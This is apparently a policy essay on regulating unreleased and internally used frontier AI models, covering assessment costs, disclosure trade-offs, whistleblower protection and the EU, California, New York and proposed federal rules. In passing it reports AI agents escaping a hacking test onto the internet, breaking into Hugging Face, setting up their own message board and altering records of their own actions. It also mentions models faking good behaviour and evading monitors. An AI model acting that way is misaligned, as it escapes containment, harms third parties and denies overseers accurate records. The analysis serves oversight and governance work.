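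These rules apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI also intends to test the alignment of models it uses only internally or to help train other models, and to set thresholds for intervening during training. Depending on how severe a problem is, staff would contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI has therefore accepted much of the case for early duties in its own practice, though it can change its mind.

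The delay seems to have been short. By October, AFP had reported that an engineer outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an old letter.

Anthropic faced similar disruptions. As well as the month-long freeze in April, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. Neither company has given a total cost for these measures.

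Not all of these costs should be counted against early assessment. Much of Anthropic's security work also protects its customers and trade secrets, so it would have been worth doing anyway. OpenAI's pause resulted partly from finding a problem late. Its agents had been getting onto the internet since May, and a smaller interruption then might have avoided the larger one in July. A fair comparison would weigh the time and money spent on checking against the time and money spent on cleaning up, rather than assume that nothing would go wrong.

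Some of the burden falls on safety research, which often needs the same models and machines. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which is a sensible way to limit that burden.

Official estimates of compliance costs are much lower, mainly because they leave out monitoring a frontier model and stopping when something looks wrong, which can be very expensive. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, with perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making developers report on their largest training runs and estimated that this would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, roughly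 the working time of two or three people.

### When assessment is worth the money

Whether risk assessment is worth the money depends on how much harm it prevents. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a developer carries out 300 training runs a year and that assessing each one costs $100,000, or $30 million in total. Suppose also that the chance of one of the runs causing a serious incident in a given year is 10% without assessment and 5% if every run is assessed.

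The developer would spend $30 million to remove a 5% chance of an incident. The spending pays for itself only if the incident would cost more than $600 million, because 5% of $600 million is $30 million.

Suppose the developer can identify the riskiest runs, and the top 30 account for 80% of the risk. Assessing only those 30 runs costs $3 million and cuts the chance of an incident by four percentage points instead of five. The assessment is worth its cost if an incident would cause a loss of more than $75 million.

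So far the example has counted everyone's losses. Suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the loss, and the rest falls on people whose computers its model damages. A developer that considered only its own money would want the full assessment only if the total loss exceeded $3 billion.

| Choice | Yearly cost | Fall in the chance of an incident | Worthwhile for everyone together if the loss exceeds | Worthwhile for the developer alone if the loss exceeds |
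|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess all 300 runs | $30 million | 5 percentage points | $600 million | $3 billion |
| Assess only the riskiest 30 | $3 million | 4 percentage points | $75 million | $375 million |
| Having assessed those 30, assess the other 270 too | $27 million | 1 percentage point | $2.7 billion | $13.5 billion |

The last row matters most for designing a law. Assessing everything is better than assessing nothing if an incident would cost more than $600 million, but a legislature can also choose the selective version. Compared with that version, the other 270 assessments cost $27 million and remove only one more percentage point of risk, so they are worth adding only if an incident would cost more than $2.7 billion.

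If an incident would cost $1 billion, full assessment prevents $50 million of expected loss for $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. Selective assessment prevents $40 million for $3 million, a net gain of $37 million, so it is the better policy. If the incident would cost $10 billion, full assessment has the larger net gain. Much of the disagreement between people who want duties for every training run and people who want them only for the riskiest runs may be about how bad the worst case is.

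The developer's column shows why some duties may need to be compulsory even when they are cheap. If an incident would cost $200 million, assessing the riskiest 30 runs costs $3 million and prevents $8 million of expected loss. But the developer itself would save only $1.6 million, so it would be financially better off skipping the assessment. Making the developer pay for all the damage would remove this gap, provided that victims could identify it and it could afford to pay.

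The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If assessment reduced the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the full version would pay only above $3 billion. A tenth might be realistic for forecasts made before training, which can predict little. The flat price is unrealistic, because $100,000 is negligible for a run that costs hundreds of millions but would make a student's $2,000 experiment unaffordable.

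Selective assessment pays for itself at a much smaller loss than full assessment only because the developer can pick out the dangerous runs. Thirty runs chosen at random would carry about 10% of the risk, so assessing them would pay for itself only if the loss exceeded $600 million, as with full assessment. A short screening form for every run could therefore be a good investment. At $2,000 a form, screening all 300 runs would cost $600,000. The screening and the 30 full assessments together would still pay for themselves if the loss exceeded $90 million, as long as the developer could identify the dangerous runs from the forms.

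Real training runs are less separate than those in the example. The OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, and it set up a new one when it was tested. A habit that a model picks up in an unassessed run can cause trouble in a later one, so the 270 "safe" runs may be riskier than they look. Developers also reuse training environments, so repairing a faulty one benefits every later run that uses it, which makes some checks more worthwhile than they appear in the example.

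## Secrecy and what developers should disclose

A developer that assesses its unreleased models still has to decide who sees the results. If only the company sees them, nobody else can tell whether the assessment was any good. But publishing everything could do real damage, so developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some results.

### The case for secrecy

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. A report on an unreleased model might reveal that a company has begun a large training run months before its rivals expected one, or how it divides its chips between research and customers. METR puts model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four classes of data.

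Disclosure can also help thieves. A model becomes a more attractive target once they know it can break into operating systems, and a detailed account of its security would help them plan the theft. Delaney and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish their penetration tests, in which experts try to break into their systems. They add that a misbehaving model might read the report too, and could evade its monitors more easily if it knew exactly what they looked for.

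Rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the model's full reasoning hidden, but about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model. DeepSeek might have got there anyway, though the announcement can only have encouraged it. News that an internal model had greatly sped up a company's research could have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, worry that revealing a big shift of computing power towards internal work could push a company's competitors to do the same.

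Some findings are dangerous to publish. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompt would help attackers far more than it would help the public judge the developer. Apollo Research accepts that its work could sometimes pose risks if certain people saw it, so it shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

A company that must publish whatever it finds may also look less carefully, just as strict duties could discourage thorough testing. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem with internal governance. It is probably the hardest objection to answer, because the disclosure rule would make disclosures less informative.

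### What people exposed to the risk need to know

METR replied, in its essay on danger before deployment, that the public deserves to know how a company is reducing the risks it imposes on other people. To judge whether a company is careful, people need to know who can stop a dangerous test, whether anyone independent has checked the containment, and what has gone wrong so far. They don't need the training method or a working cyberattack to make that judgment.

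The United States made a similar distinction for chemical plants. Plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must estimate how many people a worst-case leak could reach. In 1999, Congress restricted access to these estimates because it worried that terrorists would use them to choose targets if they were all online. The public can still read them in federal reading rooms, where visitors can take notes on a limited number of plants each month but can't make copies. This lets neighbours learn about the danger without the government publishing a list of the best targets.

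People outside an AI company may not know that a model exists. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, and the company blamed human error.

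The draft described Mythos as by far the most powerful model Anthropic had developed and far ahead of every other model at hacking. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 30 days, and some customers were already trying it. Most other people, including many whose software it might be able to break into, learned of the model because a blog was badly configured.

The leak didn't expose the model's weights, and the public learned of Mythos Preview only 12 days before Anthropic announced it. But Anthropic had written the leaked draft announcement because it was planning a launch, and a company that never means to release a model may not write an announcement that could leak.

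Supporters of secrecy can also cite the episode. Anthropic had strong reasons to protect that draft and still failed, and each extra organisation that holds a sensitive document could expose it by getting its own settings wrong.

### Public, regulators and vetted reviewers

Most arguments for secrecy are about publication. They are much weaker as reasons against telling a regulator, or an outside reviewer whom the company has vetted and who has promised confidentiality.

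A regulator can demand records and punish a company for falsifying them. It can also keep those records confidential, as California does with the summaries that large developers file. Delaney and colleagues think that a regulator with the legal authority to see important safety information should generally get it, even if it is confidential. However, a regulator may lack staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

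Outside reviewers are more likely to have that expertise, but they usually need the company's permission. They also have to keep one client's secrets from another. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers who are evaluating the model see its answers. METR warns its staff that a meeting title on a room-booking screen can reveal a secret. Truthfully denying that METR has access to a model can also reveal one, because people can work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

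Such precautions can fail. In March 2026 a thief stole METR's access key and used roughly $600,000 worth of credits before METR stopped the thief about three weeks later. METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, so the theft didn't stand out. A similar theft of a key to an unreleased model would be much worse, which is another reason for reviewers to work on the developer's own machines.

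Trade secret law should make this kind of sharing easier, because a developer that can sue a reviewer for leaking has less reason to refuse the review. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Mark Lemley's suggestion that legal protection lets companies spend less on physical barriers and perhaps share more.

### A guide to reporting on internal use

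Delaney and colleagues wrote their 2026 guide mainly for companies' safety teams. They propose a single kind of report that would suit the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

Under the guide, a company reports on an internal system that is riskier than anything the company has released. The system might be more capable or have fewer safeguards. The company might also have trained it in a new way that makes its aims harder to check, for example by letting it reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool wouldn't normally require a report.

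The report should make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe to use. If the risk rises or a serious unforeseen incident occurs, the company has 14 days to update the argument. The company also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a big one.

The guide covers the risk that a model does something harmful on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Delaney and colleagues leave out hackers without inside help, because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one.

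The company assesses both dangers by considering means, motive and opportunity. A model has the means if it could sabotage research without its monitors noticing. Evidence about its motive includes how it behaves in staged situations where it seems to be unobserved. Its opportunity depends on which systems it can reach and who checks its work. An employee's means include any help the internal model gives beyond what public models offer. Background checks and past security violations are evidence about motive, and opportunity depends on who can reach the weights or use a version with reduced safeguards.

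Delaney and colleagues expect some of these arguments to last longer than others. "Our model isn't capable enough to do this" will stop being true as models improve. "Our controls would catch it" is convincing only if people regularly test the controls by attacking them. They think "our model wouldn't want to" will probably matter most in the long run, but it is very hard to prove because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

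The guide has some sensible protections against self-serving reports. Companies should give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any of the usual evidence. Material about insider threats would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, since it could show a malicious employee where the gaps are.

The guide compares each internal system with the company's own released models, so a company that had already released something dangerous would have to report on fewer of its internal models than a more cautious competitor would. A fixed standard, or a comparison with what the whole industry has released, would avoid rewarding the less cautious company.

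Reports can also arrive too late. If OpenAI had treated the alarm of 27 June 2026 as a serious incident, the 14-day deadline would have fallen on 11 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Delaney and colleagues accept that reports can't replace technical safeguards and that the regulator's ability to judge reports limits their usefulness.

### Benefits and costs of each disclosure

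Charnock and colleagues start from a list of questions instead of a safety case. They sort the answers into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and consider what a company would risk by disclosing each answer. A list of facts is easier to check than a long argument, but readers must decide for themselves whether the facts show that a system is safe.

Charnock and colleagues ask about capabilities, specifically how internal models differ from public ones and how well the internal models do on tests of AI research. The answers would show outsiders how fast AI is advancing inside companies, but could also reveal a company's research strategy. The researchers suggest that companies tell regulators first and publish after a short delay, or publish only rounded figures for computing power.

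Information about usage covers the tasks a model does, how long it works without human guidance, and how many of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. Disclosing this could reveal a clever way of working, though a company can avoid that by giving only a general summary. It could also embarrass the company by showing that hardly anyone checks the model's code. Charnock and colleagues admit that nothing fully prevents this embarrassment, but argue that a company is better off discovering the lack of checks before something goes wrong.

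Safety mitigations include training that shapes a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch it misbehaving. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a particular weakness. Details of a monitor or filter are more sensitive and should go to trusted reviewers rather than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American government testers try to defeat non-public versions of their filters, then used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing them could have given criminals the same chance to find weaknesses.

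Governance includes banned uses, rules for staff, and roughly how many people have access to a model. Most of this is safe to publish in outline, but publishing it could encourage complacency, since a company might defend poor rules by pointing to a competitor's worse ones.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four disclosures that they think offer a lot of benefit at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
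- how its internal models' abilities broadly differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards the internal models have
- how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

They conclude that companies can manage most of the risks by publishing summaries and keeping the details for regulators and reviewers. That seems right for these four items. They are less convincing about cost, because they don't estimate it, though they expect most of it to come from setting up the reports. Their definition of internal deployment could also leave out a model that is only being tested, as Kwon and Casper's definition does.

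They also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report could later count against them. But that would require somebody to find out the truth. If no outsider could check, a company could spend years understating how much its staff rely on a model.

### METR's review of four companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the best test so far of whether outsiders can examine developers' internal systems without disclosing everything they learn. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving.

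METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could include in a public report covering all of them. They saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it, which METR says was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

The review covered each company's internal use of AI as a whole and was not timed to a product launch. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview during the four-week assessment period, which ended ten days before the leak. A review on this schedule can cover models that the public doesn't yet know about and models that the company never releases.

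METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

The generous terms let each company remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was important to its conclusions. METR says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could also withdraw without this being disclosed, provided it had not yet approved any of its information for publication, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

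METR acknowledges that, to keep good relations with the companies, it didn't object to every redaction and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers or legislators might want them.

The review shows that four competitors can trust the same outsider with their secrets. It was much weaker as a way of holding them to account, because a company that disliked the findings could have left. US rules partly address this problem in financial auditing. When a public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose certain disagreements. Rules could require AI companies to do the same when a safety review ends early.

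Reviewers can also tell readers whether a redaction matters. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report using a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark any conclusions that relied on private evidence. This is more useful to readers than a redaction accompanied only by the company's assurance that nothing important was removed.

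Outside review may soon be more common. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as still a form of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The audits will help with unreleased models only if auditors can see models that have no launch date and companies can't quietly replace auditors they dislike.

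### Who should see what

The table gives a reasonable division for a frontier developer. A small university project would have much less to report.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Vetted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a much more capable internal model exists | Yes, after a short delay | Yes, promptly | Yes |
| Banned uses, and who can stop a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents that affect outsiders | A summary, once repairs are under way | A full account, promptly | A full account |
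| Results of dangerous-capability tests | General conclusions | Detailed results | Results, methods and access to the model |
| Monitoring and security | A general description | Details in a confidential annex | Enough detail to test them |
| Training methods and computing plans | No | Only what a legal duty depends on | Only what the review depends on |
| Working attacks or weapons instructions | No | Only specialists who need them | Only specialists who need them |
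| Model weights | No | No copy | Access on the developer's machines, but no copy |

The first row is the most debatable. Announcing a powerful model will interest thieves and rivals, and a company might reasonably want a few weeks to secure the model first. But spies may find out anyway, and an indefinite delay would leave the public relying on leaks. If the model finds a flaw, the company should immediately tell the people who can repair it, even if it has not announced the model.

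Companies are also more likely to investigate worrying results if they can report sensitive details privately to regulators and reviewers, without immediate publicity. But they shouldn't use this confidentiality to hide harm from the people who suffered it.

### What whistleblower protection adds

All these arrangements depend on the company telling somebody the truth. Employees may be the only people who know when it hasn't, but speaking up can cost them money. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

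US laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's hacking test might break out and warned the government. The test may not have been illegal, so it is unclear whether these laws would have protected the employee. Similarly, federal trade secret law lets people confidentially give secrets to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

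Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues say California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have trouble meeting that standard.

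Legal protection that applies only after retaliation may not be enough to persuade people to come forward. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls whistleblowing only a partial solution to trade secrecy, and notes that some laws let workers sue over retaliation, while others also offer a financial reward. The right to sue does little to reassure someone who could lose shares worth millions and spend years in court.

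Written reports would make whistleblowing easier. If a company tells a regulator that a human expert reviews every change to its training code, an engineer who knows this is false can report the false statement without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. A confidential channel to the regulator would also let the engineer hand over evidence without publishing a dangerous finding.

Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help when nobody has noticed the problem, as with Anthropic's January break-in, which went undiscovered for seven months. Protection also needs to cover contractors, who talk to some unreleased models long before the public hears of them. An amendment by Grassley and Senator Chris Coons to the annual defence bill would protect contractors as well as employees.

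## What current and proposed laws require for unreleased models

Large developers must send confidential summaries to the State of California, one of the few legal duties that already apply to models nobody outside the company can use. As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has three major proposals before it and has passed none.

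CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they manage severe risks. This consensus does not settle whether a framework must cover a model before its release, and the laws differ considerably on that point.

### The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two research exemptions. One, in Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption depends on the system's purpose and can last as long as the system does. A network that a university built only to study how networks learn would qualify, even if the researchers ran it for years.

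Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model until it is placed on the market or put into service. The work can be entirely commercial, because Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this exemption to "product-oriented" research. For example, a company building a tool to screen job applicants is exempt during development but must comply with the Act once it sells the tool.

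Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The rules for general-purpose models would therefore normally not cover an exploratory training run at a frontier laboratory, however capable the resulting model. The word "before" is an awkward fit for a model that will never go on the market, but the rules probably don't cover such a model either, since they bind companies that place models on the EU market.

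Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Trying out an experimental hiring tool on real applicants could fit that definition, but an agent's accidental escape from a sandbox onto the internet probably wouldn't.

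The exemptions also remove only the AI Act's requirements. A developer whose experimental model copies personal data from someone else's server is still subject to data protection law.

### Using a model inside the company

Under the AI Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A company that builds an AI system to choose which of its European staff to promote therefore loses the Article 2(8) exemption once it starts using the system, even though it has no customers for it. Under Recital 25, a system used for research, such as an ordinary coding assistant used by scientists, remains under the Act unless its developer made it solely for scientific research.

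The EU AI Act's rules on "putting into service" have limited effect on frontier models because the Act defines the term only for AI systems, meaning finished tools that people can use. Its duties on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks apply to general-purpose models and begin when a company places a model on the market. An internal coding agent is a system, but writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so few duties apply to it. If only engineers in San Francisco use the agent, it isn't in service in the EU.

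However, Recital 97 implies that the duties for models might apply when a company uses its own model for an internal process that is essential to providing a product or service to others. It says the duties should not apply when the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential in this way and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission drew the same inference in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which list essential internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

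Since AI writes most of Anthropic's code, a lawyer could argue that the model writing it is now essential to a service that Europeans buy. Anthropic could reply that its engineers would manage without the model, or that a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles. It is unclear which side would win.

### Whether training is exempt when a release follows

The more practical dispute is about models that companies train and later sell. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it, although Article 2(8), read alone, suggests that the Act does not cover anything a company does during training. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

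These articles can be read together as imposing the duty only if the company eventually places the model on the EU market. The duty would then also cover the model's development, so a company that expects to sell a model should start assessing it during training. On a narrower reading, the company could do all of its assessment shortly before launch, as long as it considered what had happened during training.

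The narrower reading fits the duty's purpose less well, because some precautions, such as securing the weights, can't wait until launch. Article 52 also provides for early notice of some models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the 10^25 threshold, and it may learn this before training ends because it plans its computing power in advance.

The Commission's guidelines support the earlier start. They say a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes the provider's later work on the model, including reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so companies have good reason to follow its interpretation.

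This approach could unintentionally cover some experiments. A laboratory may train many versions from one pre-trained model. If one version is on sale in Europe, the others may count as part of the same model, so Article 55 could apply to an exploratory version the company never meant to release. The exclusion for research and prototyping in Article 3(63) supports the opposite conclusion. A cautious company would include such versions in its assessments.

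### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with these articles. Its safety and security chapter has the most detailed European rules for the period before release.

Companies that sign this chapter agree to run light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" during a model's development. They choose these points in advance, for example when training reaches a certain amount of compute, when more staff gain access, or when the model receives new tools. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They also agree to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

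The security commitments apply throughout a model's life, until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they include protection against insiders. A signatory doesn't need this protection for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

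The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code adds little for a model that will never go on the market. It explains how to comply with the Act, so it can't easily create duties for a model the Act doesn't cover. A signatory might still run the same tests on its exploratory models, but the Commission would have trouble punishing it for stopping.

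### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one intended to use more than that. A company can therefore become a frontier developer during its first large training run, before it has a product to sell. Most of the duties relevant to unreleased models apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

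SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A developer can therefore give a model to its whole staff, thousands of contractors and a government testing team without deploying it. The developer has to publish a transparency report about a new model only when it deploys the model.

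The law deals with internal use separately. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, and then follow it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight
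- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, by employees as well as outsiders.

The law sets no minimum standard for these plans. A company that fails to check its sandboxes before a test would therefore break the law if it had promised to check them before every test, but might not if it had made no such promise.

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A careless company could use the word "any" as an excuse, saying that it had carried out no assessment and had nothing to summarise. It would then have to explain how it was managing the risk, which its framework is supposed to describe.

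SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A summary of catastrophic risks could therefore be accurate and still omit the chance that a model will break into a small company and delete its records.

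The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These events count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
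- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Under the law's wording on theft, a foreign spy agency could copy the most capable model in California, and the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. The state would want to know much sooner, since it can do very little about a theft after the thief has used the weights.

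California's position that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold makes sense under the parts of the definition that require an injury. It is less clearly right under the part about deception, because some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, which isn't obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. But someone would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to do from a few altered records.

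Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties against large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the current one. It prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a company's own use of a frontier model as deployment unless that use was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate the model. It could therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally.

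Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. It dropped the prohibition and, like SB 53, relies on a published framework and summaries of the risks from internal use.

New York still goes further in a few ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write more detailed rules. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

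A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that developers must report. New York's definition of such incidents largely follows California's, so a break-in that injured nobody would probably go unreported in both states. The new office could matter more than the deadline, because its staff will be able to question developers and compare their answers.

### SB 1047, an attempt to start before training

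Requirements under California's SB 1047 would have started much earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some adapted versions.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and build in a way to shut it down completely. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol saying how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. It would not have needed the state's permission for any of this, so SB 1047 was less strict than the approval plan in *Certified Safe*.

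Before using the model for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These duties would have applied even if staff only wanted to use the model for their own work before launch.

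The bill covered incidents more broadly than SB 53 in one respect. It included either a model acting autonomously in ways a user had not requested or a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if no one was injured, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report such an incident.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He didn't reject early duties as such, but a law that depends on the setting in which people use a model is hard to apply to one that is still in training. SB 53, which he signed a year later, omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties before training.

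### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties and dates the bill to 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, connected the bill to the attack, saying that an advanced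 AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes internal use and evaluation by outsiders. A company would become a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to write a framework and use their risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. They would also have to summarise the risks of internal use every three months, unless the government agreed to a different schedule.

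One duty does start with development. A large developer couldn't "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would give officials contacts at the company, but otherwise only its name, offices and main owners. The company would pay a fee, and the government couldn't refuse permission on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

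Outside scrutiny would depend on the developer's size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years, would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed private organisation. These assessors would examine internal use as well as released models, report at least every six months, and judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

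They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is hard even for a product with millions of users. It is harder for an exploratory model, because most of the benefit is whatever the company might learn from it, and only the company can estimate that.

The bill improves on state law most clearly in its definition of an incident. Losing control of a frontier model would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would the theft of its weights. The developer would have 72 hours to report either. The exception for tests covers only deception that the test was designed to elicit, so the bill avoids the broad exclusion for "structured testing" in the AI Kill Switch Act.

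The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover models the developer made by altering the original's weights, so the developer couldn't avoid it by training the model a little more. But the threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as California's, so an agent that broke into one company after another might not meet it until the damage seemed likely to exceed $1 billion.

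The bill's computing-power threshold is a bigger weakness. Officials could raise it above 10^26 but not lower it. More efficient training has already brought some of Anthropic's frontier models below it, and officials would have to ask Congress to cover those models.

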